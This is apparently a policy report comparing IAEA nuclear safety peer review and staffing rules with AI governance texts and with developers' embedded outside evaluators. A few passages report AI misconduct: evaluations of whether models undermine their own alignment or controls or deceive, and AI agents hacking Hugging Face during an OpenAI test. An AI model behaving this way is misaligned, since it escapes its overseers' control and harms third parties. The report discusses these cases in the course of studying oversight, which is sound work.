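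The most worrying feature of the French system may be that it has only one operator. The ASNR points out that EDF's reactors are so alike that a single design or maintenance fault can affect all of them. Likewise, if EDF's course leaves out an important kind of accident, as the training at Three Mile Island did, crews in every French control room will have the same gap in their training, and no other French company will be there to show a different way to train them. The ASNR could guard against this without certifying hundreds of people. Every year it could pick a few crews at random, test them on the simulator with its own scenario, as it did at Flamanville, and publish how many passed.

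## Checking compliance through international peer review

The French state owns EDF and appoints the head of the authority that inspects it, so it helps if people from other countries review both. In international peer review, foreign specialists check a plant or a regulator against the IAEA's standards. Two of the IAEA's types of mission are especially relevant to management and staffing. An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) visits a plant, and the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines a regulator and the law it operates under. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety also review one another every three years.

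| | OSART | IRRS | Convention review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for it | The host state | The host government | Nobody, since every party has to take part |
| Who reviews | Two IAEA staff and up to 16 outside experts | In Canada in 2019, 20 regulators from 17 countries and four IAEA staff | The other parties, in seven groups |
| Length | Usually two and a half to three weeks | 11 days in Canada | Two weeks |
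| Findings | Recommendations, suggestions and good practices | The same | Challenges, suggestions, good practices and areas of good performance |
| Follow-up | A smaller team returns after 12 to 18 months | A smaller team returned to Canada after almost five years | The next meeting |
| Publication | After 90 days, unless the host country objects | Canada published its report | National reports appear 90 days after the meeting, unless the country objects |

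### How a plant mission works

According to IAEA guidance (2023), the leader of an OSART mission visits the plant 12 to 18 months in advance to agree the scope. The plant then assesses itself against the standards. It also sends the team a package of documents at least a month before the mission (IAEA, *Preparing for an OSART mission*). Outside reviewers need at least ten years in the nuclear field and five as supervisors, and none may come from the host country.

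At an operating plant, the mission normally covers ten areas. The first two are leadership and management for safety, and training and qualification. Reviewers read documents, interview staff and watch people work. A training reviewer might sit in on a simulator session, and a leadership reviewer might ask what managers did about the last few fault reports. The whole team meets for an hour every day to compare observations, so a single harsh or lenient reviewer has less influence on the result. Each recommendation or suggestion must cite the IAEA standard it is based on.

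Suppose a review team finds two field operators at work who never finished their practical placements. It would record both cases, cite the requirement for qualified staff in SSR-2/2, and recommend that the plant complete people's training before authorizing them. About four reviewers would later return and grade the plant's response as "issue resolved", "satisfactory progress to date" or "insufficient progress to date". Even if both operators had finished their placements by then, the reviewers couldn't grade the issue as resolved unless the plant had also dealt with the root cause. If the cause was a shortage of tutors, and the plant had hired more who hadn't started yet, the reviewers could record "satisfactory progress to date".

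These missions are particularly useful in France, where EDF is the only operator. The French regulator, ASN, requests them in coordination with EDF and reported one at Nogent-sur-Seine in 2024.

The long notice is a weakness, because an OSART team sees a plant that has had a year to prepare. EDF's poor showing in the unannounced exercise at Flamanville suggests how much advance notice can matter. The host can also ask the IAEA to change the list of review areas. The usual mission reviews a plant, so it covers little of what the chief executive or the board does, although the IAEA has occasionally reviewed a company's head office, including EDF's in 2014.

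### What the reviewers found in Canada

Before the IRRS team arrived in Ottawa in September 2019, Canada had assessed its own system and drafted an action plan. The team interviewed staff at the CNSC, the Canadian regulator, and watched its inspectors work at reactors, a hospital and several other sites. The IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Canada* (2019) contains four recommendations, 16 suggestions and six good practices. It warns readers not to compare these numbers with those for other countries.

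The findings on staff and management were mild. The team praised the CNSC's staffing plan, under which it had hired more than 80 recent graduates since 2015. But the CNSC had trouble keeping enough inspectors for radiation devices, and new types of reactor would need new skills. The team therefore suggested that the CNSC "should consider continuing to focus on" its plan, wording so weak that almost any action would seem to comply with it.

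The team also suggested gathering the CNSC's safety policy, which was scattered over several documents, into one. It based this on the paragraph of GSR Part 2 that makes senior management responsible for a safety policy. That paragraph doesn't require a single document, so the suggestion arguably went beyond the standard.

The review team asked less of the CNSC on safety culture. Requirement 14 of GSR Part 2 calls for independent assessments of leadership and safety culture as well as self-assessments. The CNSC had done a thorough self-assessment between 2016 and 2018, but it told the team that its internal audits didn't include an independent assessment of safety culture. The report nevertheless counts the CNSC's regular staff surveys as independent assessments, although surveying an organization's own employees seems much closer to self-assessment. The team made no formal finding on the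 matter and only encouraged the CNSC to cover the assessment of leadership and safety culture more fully in its management manual.

Another team was stricter with the IAEA itself, which has laboratories and an internal regulator that oversees them. World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* lists independent assessment of that regulator's leadership and safety culture among the team's recommendations. The recommendation is a little embarrassing for the agency that wrote Requirement 14, but outsiders' willingness to make it is a point in favour of peer review.

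### Did Canada act on the findings?

A follow-up team of seven experts and three IAEA staff spent a week in Ottawa in June 2024. It closed two of the four recommendations and 10 of the 16 suggestions, according to the IAEA (2024). The CNSC now had its safety policy in one place, and the team praised its staffing plan. The open areas the IAEA highlighted concerned radiation protection, such as dose constraints for the public, rather than managers or staff.

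A year earlier, the CNSC's own *Follow-Up Audit to the 2019 Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission* had revealed more about how this work was going than either mission did. The actions it sampled were complete or on track, but the committee that was supposed to oversee the actions had dissolved in 2021, and four people in turn had served as coordinator since February 2020. Staff told a management committee in October 2022 that nine of 17 actions were complete, but in February 2023 the coordinator reported that only three of 16 were. Nine of the 16 had missed at least one internal deadline and been given a later one.

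The pandemic explains part of this. The auditors also heard that the project team regarded its internal deadlines as artificial, and that what mattered was finishing before the IAEA came back. The prospect of the return visit therefore seems to have done more than the report to get the work finished. If so, waiting almost five years for it was a mistake. ASN says IAEA follow-up missions usually take place after 18 months to four years.

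CNSC's *2024 IRRS follow-up mission report* explains that the open items go into Canada's next report under the Convention, where other countries can question them. Canada will also give its reasons there for closing some of them, so a country can end the process by arguing that it needn't do what the team suggested. Canada is entitled to do this because the standards don't bind it, but it at least has to make that argument to other regulators.

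### France

EU law requires periodic peer review of nuclear regulators, and ASN notes that an IRRS mission is one way to meet this requirement. France therefore has less choice than Canada about whether to invite reviewers, but no less choice about what to do with their advice.

An IRRS team reviewed ASN in November 2014. On management and staff, it asked ASN to describe all its processes in its management system and to find new ways to secure enough staff and money. A follow-up team returned in 2017 and concluded that France had dealt with most of the findings. These results are of limited use for judging ASNR because they predate the merger that created it. A new team would do well to start with that merger, because foreign regulators can ask more freely than French ones whether managers tone down their experts' opinions.

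### Review meetings under the Convention

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations, answers other parties' written questions and presents the report at a meeting in Vienna. The tenth meeting took place from 13 to 24 April 2026. The Convention's *Summary Report* (2026) records that 87 of the 98 parties attended. Parties had submitted 5,481 questions and received answers to all but 79.

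Participation was uneven. Thirteen parties sent no report and 33 asked no questions. Most of these countries have no nuclear plants, so this matters little for safety. It matters more that China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, sent its report late, and that Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, didn't answer the questions it received.

The reviews are short. In the first week, 79 parties presented their reports in seven parallel groups over five days, so each group reviewed two or three countries a day. Each group then agreed on a report for each country by consensus, which presumably included the country under review. The groups identified 229 good practices and areas of good performance, and 221 challenges and suggestions. The second number is hard to interpret because a "challenge" can be either a weakness or a difficult task, according to the glossary in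 the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Canada by Country Group 4*, from the previous meeting. The parties acknowledged that the groups judged countries differently, despite checklists meant to prevent this.

Canada was credited with two good practices and given one new challenge, which was to finish acting on an independent assessment of the CNSC's safety culture. That assessment did eventually take place, but it is unclear whether the 2019 mission contributed to it.

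France also did well. ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) reports that the other countries recognized one good practice, the nuclear industry's plan for its future skills and staffing, and praised France's commitment to OSART missions. They raised two issues, the number of construction applications ASNR has to review at once and its position on running reactors for more than 60 years. Neither concerns the shortage of experienced tutors or the weak analysis of organizational causes that ASNR's inspectors found at EDF in 2025. A country can have a good national plan for skills and still have too few tutors at its plants. The countries meeting in Vienna could miss such a shortage because they work mostly from a report that France wrote itself, and only inspectors visit the plants to check who is teaching new operators.

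Politics also makes the reviews harder. Ukraine told the meeting that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation through armed conflict. Russia has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant since 2022. The summary report describes the situation without naming either country, and every party, including Russia, had to agree to the text.

The meeting was better at identifying problems that many countries share. Its list of common issues includes ageing workforces, the difficulty of attracting and keeping qualified staff, and artificial intelligence in work related to nuclear safety. On artificial intelligence, the parties stressed that prime responsibility must stay with the operating organization. The meeting's president recommended that countries describe their situation on these issues in their next reports.

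### Are the peers too lenient?

Reviewers have a reason to choose mild wording such as "should consider continuing", because they come from a small circle of people who will meet again, often with the roles reversed. Two French reviewers were on the 2019 team in Canada, ASN staff took part in IRRS work there in 2024, and a French commissioner chaired the group that reviewed Canada in 2026. CNSC staff led or joined 27 IRRS missions abroad between 2014 and 2018. Up to three observers on an OSART team come from plants that plan to host a mission. Nobody has shown that reviewers trade favours, and nuclear regulation is too specialized to supply many reviewers who don't know each other.

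The best evidence that the peer review is lenient comes from the CNSC, which takes part in it. In *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a presentation to the Commission, CNSC staff observed that the review was "not always robust" and that countries sometimes draft their own challenges. Staff also called the process valuable, so their criticism does not reflect opposition to it.

IAEA teams can't fine anyone or close a plant, and the Convention has no enforcement mechanism either. But penalties would probably make the missions worse. A plant manager who can lose money over a finding will prepare staff for interviews and keep reviewers away from the weakest department. Without that risk, the manager may show them that department and ask for help. This argument holds for a plant that wants to improve, but not for one like Davis-Besse, whose operator gave its regulator false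 information.

### Evidence that reviews change practice

The most impressive figure comes from the IAEA itself. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* reports that plants had resolved, or were making satisfactory progress on, more than 95 percent of OSART issues by the time of the follow-up mission. This figure combines resolved issues with those that reviewers only expect the plant to resolve in a reasonable time. The follow-up reviewers also belonged to the original team, so they were judging the response to their own advice. And since missions are by invitation, the plants that host them are probably more willing to change than the ones that don't.

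The IRRS figures look lower than those for plants. Canada had closed 12 of its 20 findings, or 60 percent. In Britain a follow-up team closed 29 of 43, or 67 percent, and added six new ones, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*. The comparison doesn't show that plants take peer review more seriously than regulators, because the figures count only closed findings, and a regulator often needs a minister or parliament to change the law, while a plant manager can rewrite a procedure in a week.

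National bodies can also press for or enforce peer review findings. In 2022 a committee of Canada's House of Commons urged the CNSC to carry out the 2019 recommendations, which it could do because they were public. After the mission, the CNSC also revised its documents on transport and fuel facilities to match the IAEA's standards. Once a company's licence refers to such a document, the foreign reviewers' advice becomes a legal duty. A regulator can also give force to an OSART report by checking the findings in its own inspections, where it has the power to punish.

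All of this is evidence that organizations respond to reviews, but not that they become safer. No independent study seems to have compared plants before and after an OSART mission with similar plants that didn't have one. Such a study would be difficult because serious accidents are too rare to use as a measure and the hosts are volunteers. But researchers could use unplanned shutdowns or inspection findings, as Morrow and colleagues did for safety culture, and the IAEA already keeps a database of every mission's results.

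The closest thing to an answer comes from INPO, the American nuclear industry's own body, which also sends teams to evaluate plants. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, attributes much of INPO's effectiveness to pressure from fellow executives. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut after finding operators asleep in the control room. INPO had criticized the plant for years without much result. In early 1988 INPO's president wrote a damning letter that reached the company's board, and within months the company's president and chairman had left. The shutdown was also costing the company a great deal of money, so the letter wasn't the only reason they left. But it reached people who could replace the managers, whereas an OSART team presents its conclusions to the plant manager.

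## What AI laws and standards now ask of managers and staff

In Europe and the United States, a company doesn't need a licence to train an AI model, and no regulator certifies the people who do it. Some laws and standards do set duties for managers and staff. A few of these apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The table shows the main laws and standards as of early December 2026.

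| Text | Whom it covers | Is it binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Any organization that develops, supplies or uses AI | No | A certification body, if the organization hires one |
| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU, with more duties for high-risk systems | Yes, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |
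| EN 18286 (2026) | Mainly companies that supply high-risk systems | No | The company itself and, for some products, an outside body |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter (2025) | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models that sign it | No, though the legal duties behind it are | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of frontier models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Yes, since January 2026 | The state's Attorney General |
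| New York's RAISE Act (final version 2026) | Large developers of frontier models | Yes, from January 2027 | A new state office and the Attorney General |

### ISO/IEC 42001

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system and, like GSR Part 2, uses "shall" and assigns duties to top management. Clause 5 requires top management to establish a policy and objectives for AI, provide resources, build the requirements into ordinary business processes and assign responsibilities.

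Top management must also ensure that the policy and objectives are compatible with the organization's strategic direction. Paragraph 4.3 of GSR Part 2 instead requires senior management to fit its strategy to safety. A company that plans to release a new model every month could satisfy the ISO clause by choosing AI objectives that allow this.

Clause 7.2 requires the organization to determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, make sure they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence of it. The organization sets the required level itself, so an auditor can ask for an engineer's training record but can't object that two years of experience is too little if that is what the organization's own criteria require.

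The standard also requires internal audits and regular reviews by top management. Outsiders assess an organization only if it chooses to buy a certificate from a private certification body. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. A certificate shows that a company runs a management system, but it doesn't show that the company's models are safe or that its managers are good at their jobs.

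### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act is binding, but in July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, weakened its broadest rule on staff. Article 4 used to require companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognize its risks. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that companies now only have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy and don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

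A frontier developer that gave its staff a short online course would probably comply, even without a test at the end. The weak wording makes some sense, because the article also covers a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer customers. Companies must take account of their staff's knowledge and the context in which they use AI, but the article doesn't set a stricter rule for those that build the most powerful models.

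The Act requires more for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. From 2 December 2027, for example, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants will have to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them, under Article 26. Article 14 requires the software's maker to design it so that these people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the valve light.

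For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm each match, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities. These rules are the Act's closest equivalents to the IAEA's rules for control room operators. But the employer decides what competence the overseers need, and nobody examines them.

Article 17 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to have a quality management system, including an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. Companies can implement the system in proportion to their size, which resembles the IAEA's graded approach.

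For most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, the supplier assesses its own compliance before putting the system on the market. Outside bodies check certain products, and national authorities can intervene once a system is on the market. The Digital Omnibus also gave the European Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices start even later, on 2 August 2028.

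Frontier developers avoid many of these duties because a general-purpose chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. By contrast, a nuclear company needs permission before it builds a reactor.

### EN 18286, the new European standard

The Act doesn't specify what an accountability framework should contain, but EN 18286, a new standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, provides some of the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026 as the first to support the Act. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), adapts several clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, though the final text may differ in places.

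The draft defines top management as those who direct and control an organization "at the highest level", which is almost the same wording as the IAEA's definition of senior management. But a note adds that if the management system covers only part of an organization, top management means the people who run that part. A large developer could therefore limit the system to one product division, in which case the division's head would count as top management and the chief executive would have no duties under the standard.

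Top management must provide resources and ensure that the system achieves its intended results. The company must give responsibility for the system to people with "relevant expertise and experience", and make one specific role accountable for overseeing risk management and approving risk controls. This accountability requirement is a good rule. It is much like Finland's requirement for a responsible manager in each nuclear company, except that the AI company chooses the person without a regulator's approval.

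The draft's rules on competence are looser than the IAEA's in two ways. The draft defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills, while the IAEA also includes attitudes. The draft also requires a company only to have *or have access to* the competence to understand the legal requirements and its system's purpose, and a note allows it to get that expertise from outsiders. Paragraph 4.24 of GSR Part 2, by contrast, requires a nuclear company to keep enough expertise in-house to understand its own facility.

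On safety culture, a note suggests that top management can show commitment by promoting a culture of responsible development and use. This is optional, as is a confidential channel for reporting concerns. The company must review its management system at planned intervals, and again if the investigation of a serious incident finds the system inadequate.

EN 18286 is voluntary, but it can have legal effect. Once the Commission cites a standard like this in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. In June 2026, iTeh Standards' *EN 18286* (2026) still listed the standard as "Not Harmonized", meaning that the Commission had not yet cited it. A company can also comply by other means if it can justify them, much as a nuclear company can depart from an IAEA Safety Guide if it still meets the requirement.

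### The EU code for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, security or society from the models' capabilities. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to do this. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which is the closest text to GSR Part 2 for frontier developers.

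The European Commission describes the code as voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's obligations and show the AI Office how it does so. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches those obligations up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

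The code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four tasks:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company assesses and reduces risk.
- Executives who run activities such as research and product development manage the risks that those activities create.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and may not also run the activities that create the risk.
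- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

Companies can adapt this to their own structure, but the code is clearer in one respect than the IAEA's standards, which leave unclear whether "senior management" includes the board. The code also separates the person who monitors risk from the people responsible for launching products. Under GSR Part 2, independent reviewers report to senior management, which may be the source of the commercial pressure.

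The code also asks companies to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, a company can, for example, regularly remind employees of its whistleblower policy and allow them to challenge decisions. Anonymous surveys of whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns are another sign of such a culture. The American nuclear study suggests that such surveys provide some information, but too little to judge a single company.

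Under the code, a company is supposed to release a model only if all of the model's systemic risks are acceptable, but the company decides what counts as acceptable. Outside evaluators are generally supposed to test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

The code is most specific about the competence of the people who test models. It lists three signs of suitable expertise: a doctorate or equivalent research experience, work on a recognized evaluation method, or three years of relevant applied work. These are only indications, but they resemble the IAEA's examples of experience for plant posts. The code has nothing similar for the executives who receive the test results and decide whether to release the model.

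The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows how a developer might put the code into its own documents. It has separate sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed into law on 29 September 2025, relies mainly on public disclosure. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, incorporates national and international standards, and governs its own use of its models. The framework must also describe the company's internal governance practices, but the law doesn't specify what those practices should be or what competence anyone needs.

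A Californian developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so it could make a training rule binding on itself by including it there. A Canadian nuclear company is similarly bound by the documents in its licensing basis, but the CNSC can insist on what goes into a licence. The Californian developer writes its framework alone and has a reason to promise little. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for most of the duties, earns in less than 18 hours.

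SB 53's strongest provisions are on raising concerns. It protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to act, whereas the Canadian nuclear law protects only reports to an inspector. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. They must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, so directors will find it hard to claim ignorance later. Few other provisions in these texts require safety information to reach a board.

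New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version, signed on 27 March 2026, is closer to California's law but gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the act requires safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours, but leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The law firm Steptoe notes that California also dropped audits.

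The choice of department may matter because its cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to appoint a qualified head of information security. Their boards must also understand the subject well enough to oversee it, with the help of advisers if necessary. It is unclear whether the Act gives the new AI office enough legal power to write a similar rule for frontier developers.

### No qualification for the people in charge

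None of these laws, codes and standards sets qualifications for a director, chief executive or head of safety at a frontier AI developer. They require no degree, minimum experience, course or examination, and no regulator has to approve the appointment. EN 18286 comes closest by requiring "relevant expertise and experience", but this applies to whoever is responsible for the quality management system, mainly at companies that supply high-risk products.

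From the end of 2027, EU law will require the person who oversees hiring software in a personnel department to be competent and trained, but not the executive who decides to release a frontier model. Nuclear rules have a smaller gap. The IAEA sets no qualification for company directors, but SSG-75 sets out the education and experience expected of plant managers and heads of nuclear safety.

US securities rules already require listed companies, including AI developers such as Google's parent Alphabet, to explain what experience or skills led them to choose each director. Nasdaq, where Alphabet is listed, also requires every member of a company's audit committee to be able to read basic financial statements, but it has no rule requiring anyone on an AI company's board to be able to read a model evaluation.

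### Outside assessors inside the companies

Developers have gone further than the law in giving outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This was partly prompted by the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic had signed and in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

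Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions. It expects evaluators to be experts in assessing frontier models and to be independent, so they can't hold shares in the company they evaluate. The IAEA asks plant reviewers to have at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field. A similar rule for AI would exclude almost everyone who understands the current models.

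The first results show how much the terms of access matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report under an older agreement. They saw only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing. The new team saw much more, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Reviewers who see more confidential material have more to leave out. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on redacted material.

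A committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic to justify the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White refused to give the committee the full report but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. In Canada, by contrast, a parliamentary committee could read the IAEA's recommendations and so could press the nuclear regulator to act on them.

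OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, discussions with employees and dispute resolution. Assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that examines how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

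OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

These assessors study models and their risks. An IAEA team at a power plant examines leadership first, then training, and must cite a standard for each recommendation. Even after a year inside Anthropic, METR would still have no agreed standard for judging whether the right people approve a training run, or whether they know enough to do so.

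### The AI texts beside the IAEA's

The table compares the AI texts with the main duties in GSR Part 2 and SSG-75. The entries for EN 18286 are based on its 2025 draft. The AI texts are closest to the IAEA standards on responsibility and reporting, and weakest on experience, training and authorization.

| IAEA duty | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act and EN 18286 | EU code of practice | California and New York |
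|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior management is accountable for the management system (GSR Part 2) | Similar duty for top management | Similar duty, but possibly only for the head of one division | Divides responsibility among the board, executives and auditors | Developers describe their own governance |
| Other priorities must not compromise safety (GSR Part 2) | AI objectives must fit the company's strategy | High-risk systems must meet the rules before sale | No release until risks are acceptable, as the company defines this | No |
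| Senior management provides competent staff and resources (GSR Part 2) | Yes, to the company's own criteria | Yes, for high-risk systems, to the company's own criteria | Resources for those who manage risk | No |
| The company keeps key expertise in-house (GSR Part 2) | No | No, it may rely on outsiders | No | No |
| Independent review comes before decisions significant for safety (GSR Part 2) | No | Outside checks for some products | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | No, both laws left out audits |
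| Independent experts assess leadership and safety culture (GSR Part 2) | Audits of the management system only | Reviews of the management system only | Staff surveys as one sign of a healthy culture | No |
| Staff can raise concerns safely (GSR Part 2) | A reporting process, which a company can leave out if it justifies this | Optional channel in EN 18286 | Whistleblower policy and no retaliation | Strong protection in California, none in New York's Act |
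| Each key post has expected education and experience (SSG-75) | No | "Relevant" experience for those who run the quality system | Indications for evaluators only | No |
| Training follows from an analysis of the job (SSG-75) | Training where competence is lacking | Support for AI literacy, with no set level | No | No |
| People in key posts need personal authorization (SSG-75) | No | No | No | No |

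## Drafting comparable expectations for AI developers

Nobody has yet written down what a director or head of safety at a frontier AI developer should know. An international body could do it. Many people have proposed one modelled on the IAEA since 2023, but few of them seem to have been thinking about managers' qualifications.

### Who wants an IAEA for AI

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like an IAEA. Above some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could start voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also proposed an IAEA equivalent for AI, according to the Bulletin of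 the Atomic Scientists (2024), and Altman also suggested a national regulator like the NRC.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that compare AI with nuclear technology. It sorts them by subject: the early history of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation are relatively new and fairly optimistic. They borrow ideas from nuclear power, such as risk thresholds that are set in advance and that a developer has to show it stays below.

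One of the 43, by Cha (2024), is a case study of the IAEA. According to Hatz, Cha sees promise in functions like the agency's standard setting, but warns that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and that private companies dominate AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear work.

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic raised AI safety standards at the UN Security Council. Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman asking for common standards to measure capabilities and judge whether safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and recommended that companies let in outside evaluators "similar to a food inspector". The standards they described applied to models and evidence, not to directors or executives.

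Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) calls for countries to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to make executives criminally liable for significant harm. Liability would give executives a strong reason to care about safety, but it would not ensure that they know how to read a risk report.

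Agreeing on international rules for AI is politically difficult. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control in the same week that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The United States and China also disagree about whether AI needs global guardrails, as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

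### Safety standards are not weapons inspections

Kozyulin's objection applies to only part of what the IAEA does. Its safeguards inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and countries with safeguards agreements have to let them in. Its safety staff write standards that most countries are free to ignore, and they send reviewers only when invited. Many proposals for an "IAEA for AI", and many replies to them, mix the two roles.

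The best-known reply is by Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They point out that nuclear weapons need special materials such as plutonium, whose measurable traces let inspectors expose a secret programme. AI is mostly software and leaves no such traces, so the IAEA's verification methods wouldn't work. This may be too pessimistic, since Hatz cites work by Baker (2023) arguing that checks on AI chips could make verification manageable. But the disagreement hardly matters for a standard on managers, because an inspector can find out whether a director has passed a test without detecting anything hidden in a data centre.

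Standards for people also reveal little sensitive information. Ding (2024), also in Hatz's review, studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Sharing the more complex technologies took a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A test for directors would expose very little, so rivals could probably agree on one more easily than on inspecting each other's models.

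Afina and Lewis also argued that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas everyone knew what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima. That was a reasonable point in June 2023, but it is weaker now. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test OpenAI was running, and the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre. A hack is far from a catastrophe, but it shows that a developer can lose control of its systems during a test. The IAEA's management standards also aren't limited to activities that could cause a catastrophe, since they cover hospitals too. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it too simple to think that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

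Some critics are more concerned about creating a global AI agency than about the comparison with nuclear safety. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns against an overly broad global agency without a specific mandate, and Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, stresses the limits of the model. Backovsky and Bryson (2023) defend the nuclear model against several of its critics in an article for the think tank CIRSD. A standard that covered only a handful of posts would at least avoid the problem of breadth.

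### Certifying countries instead of companies

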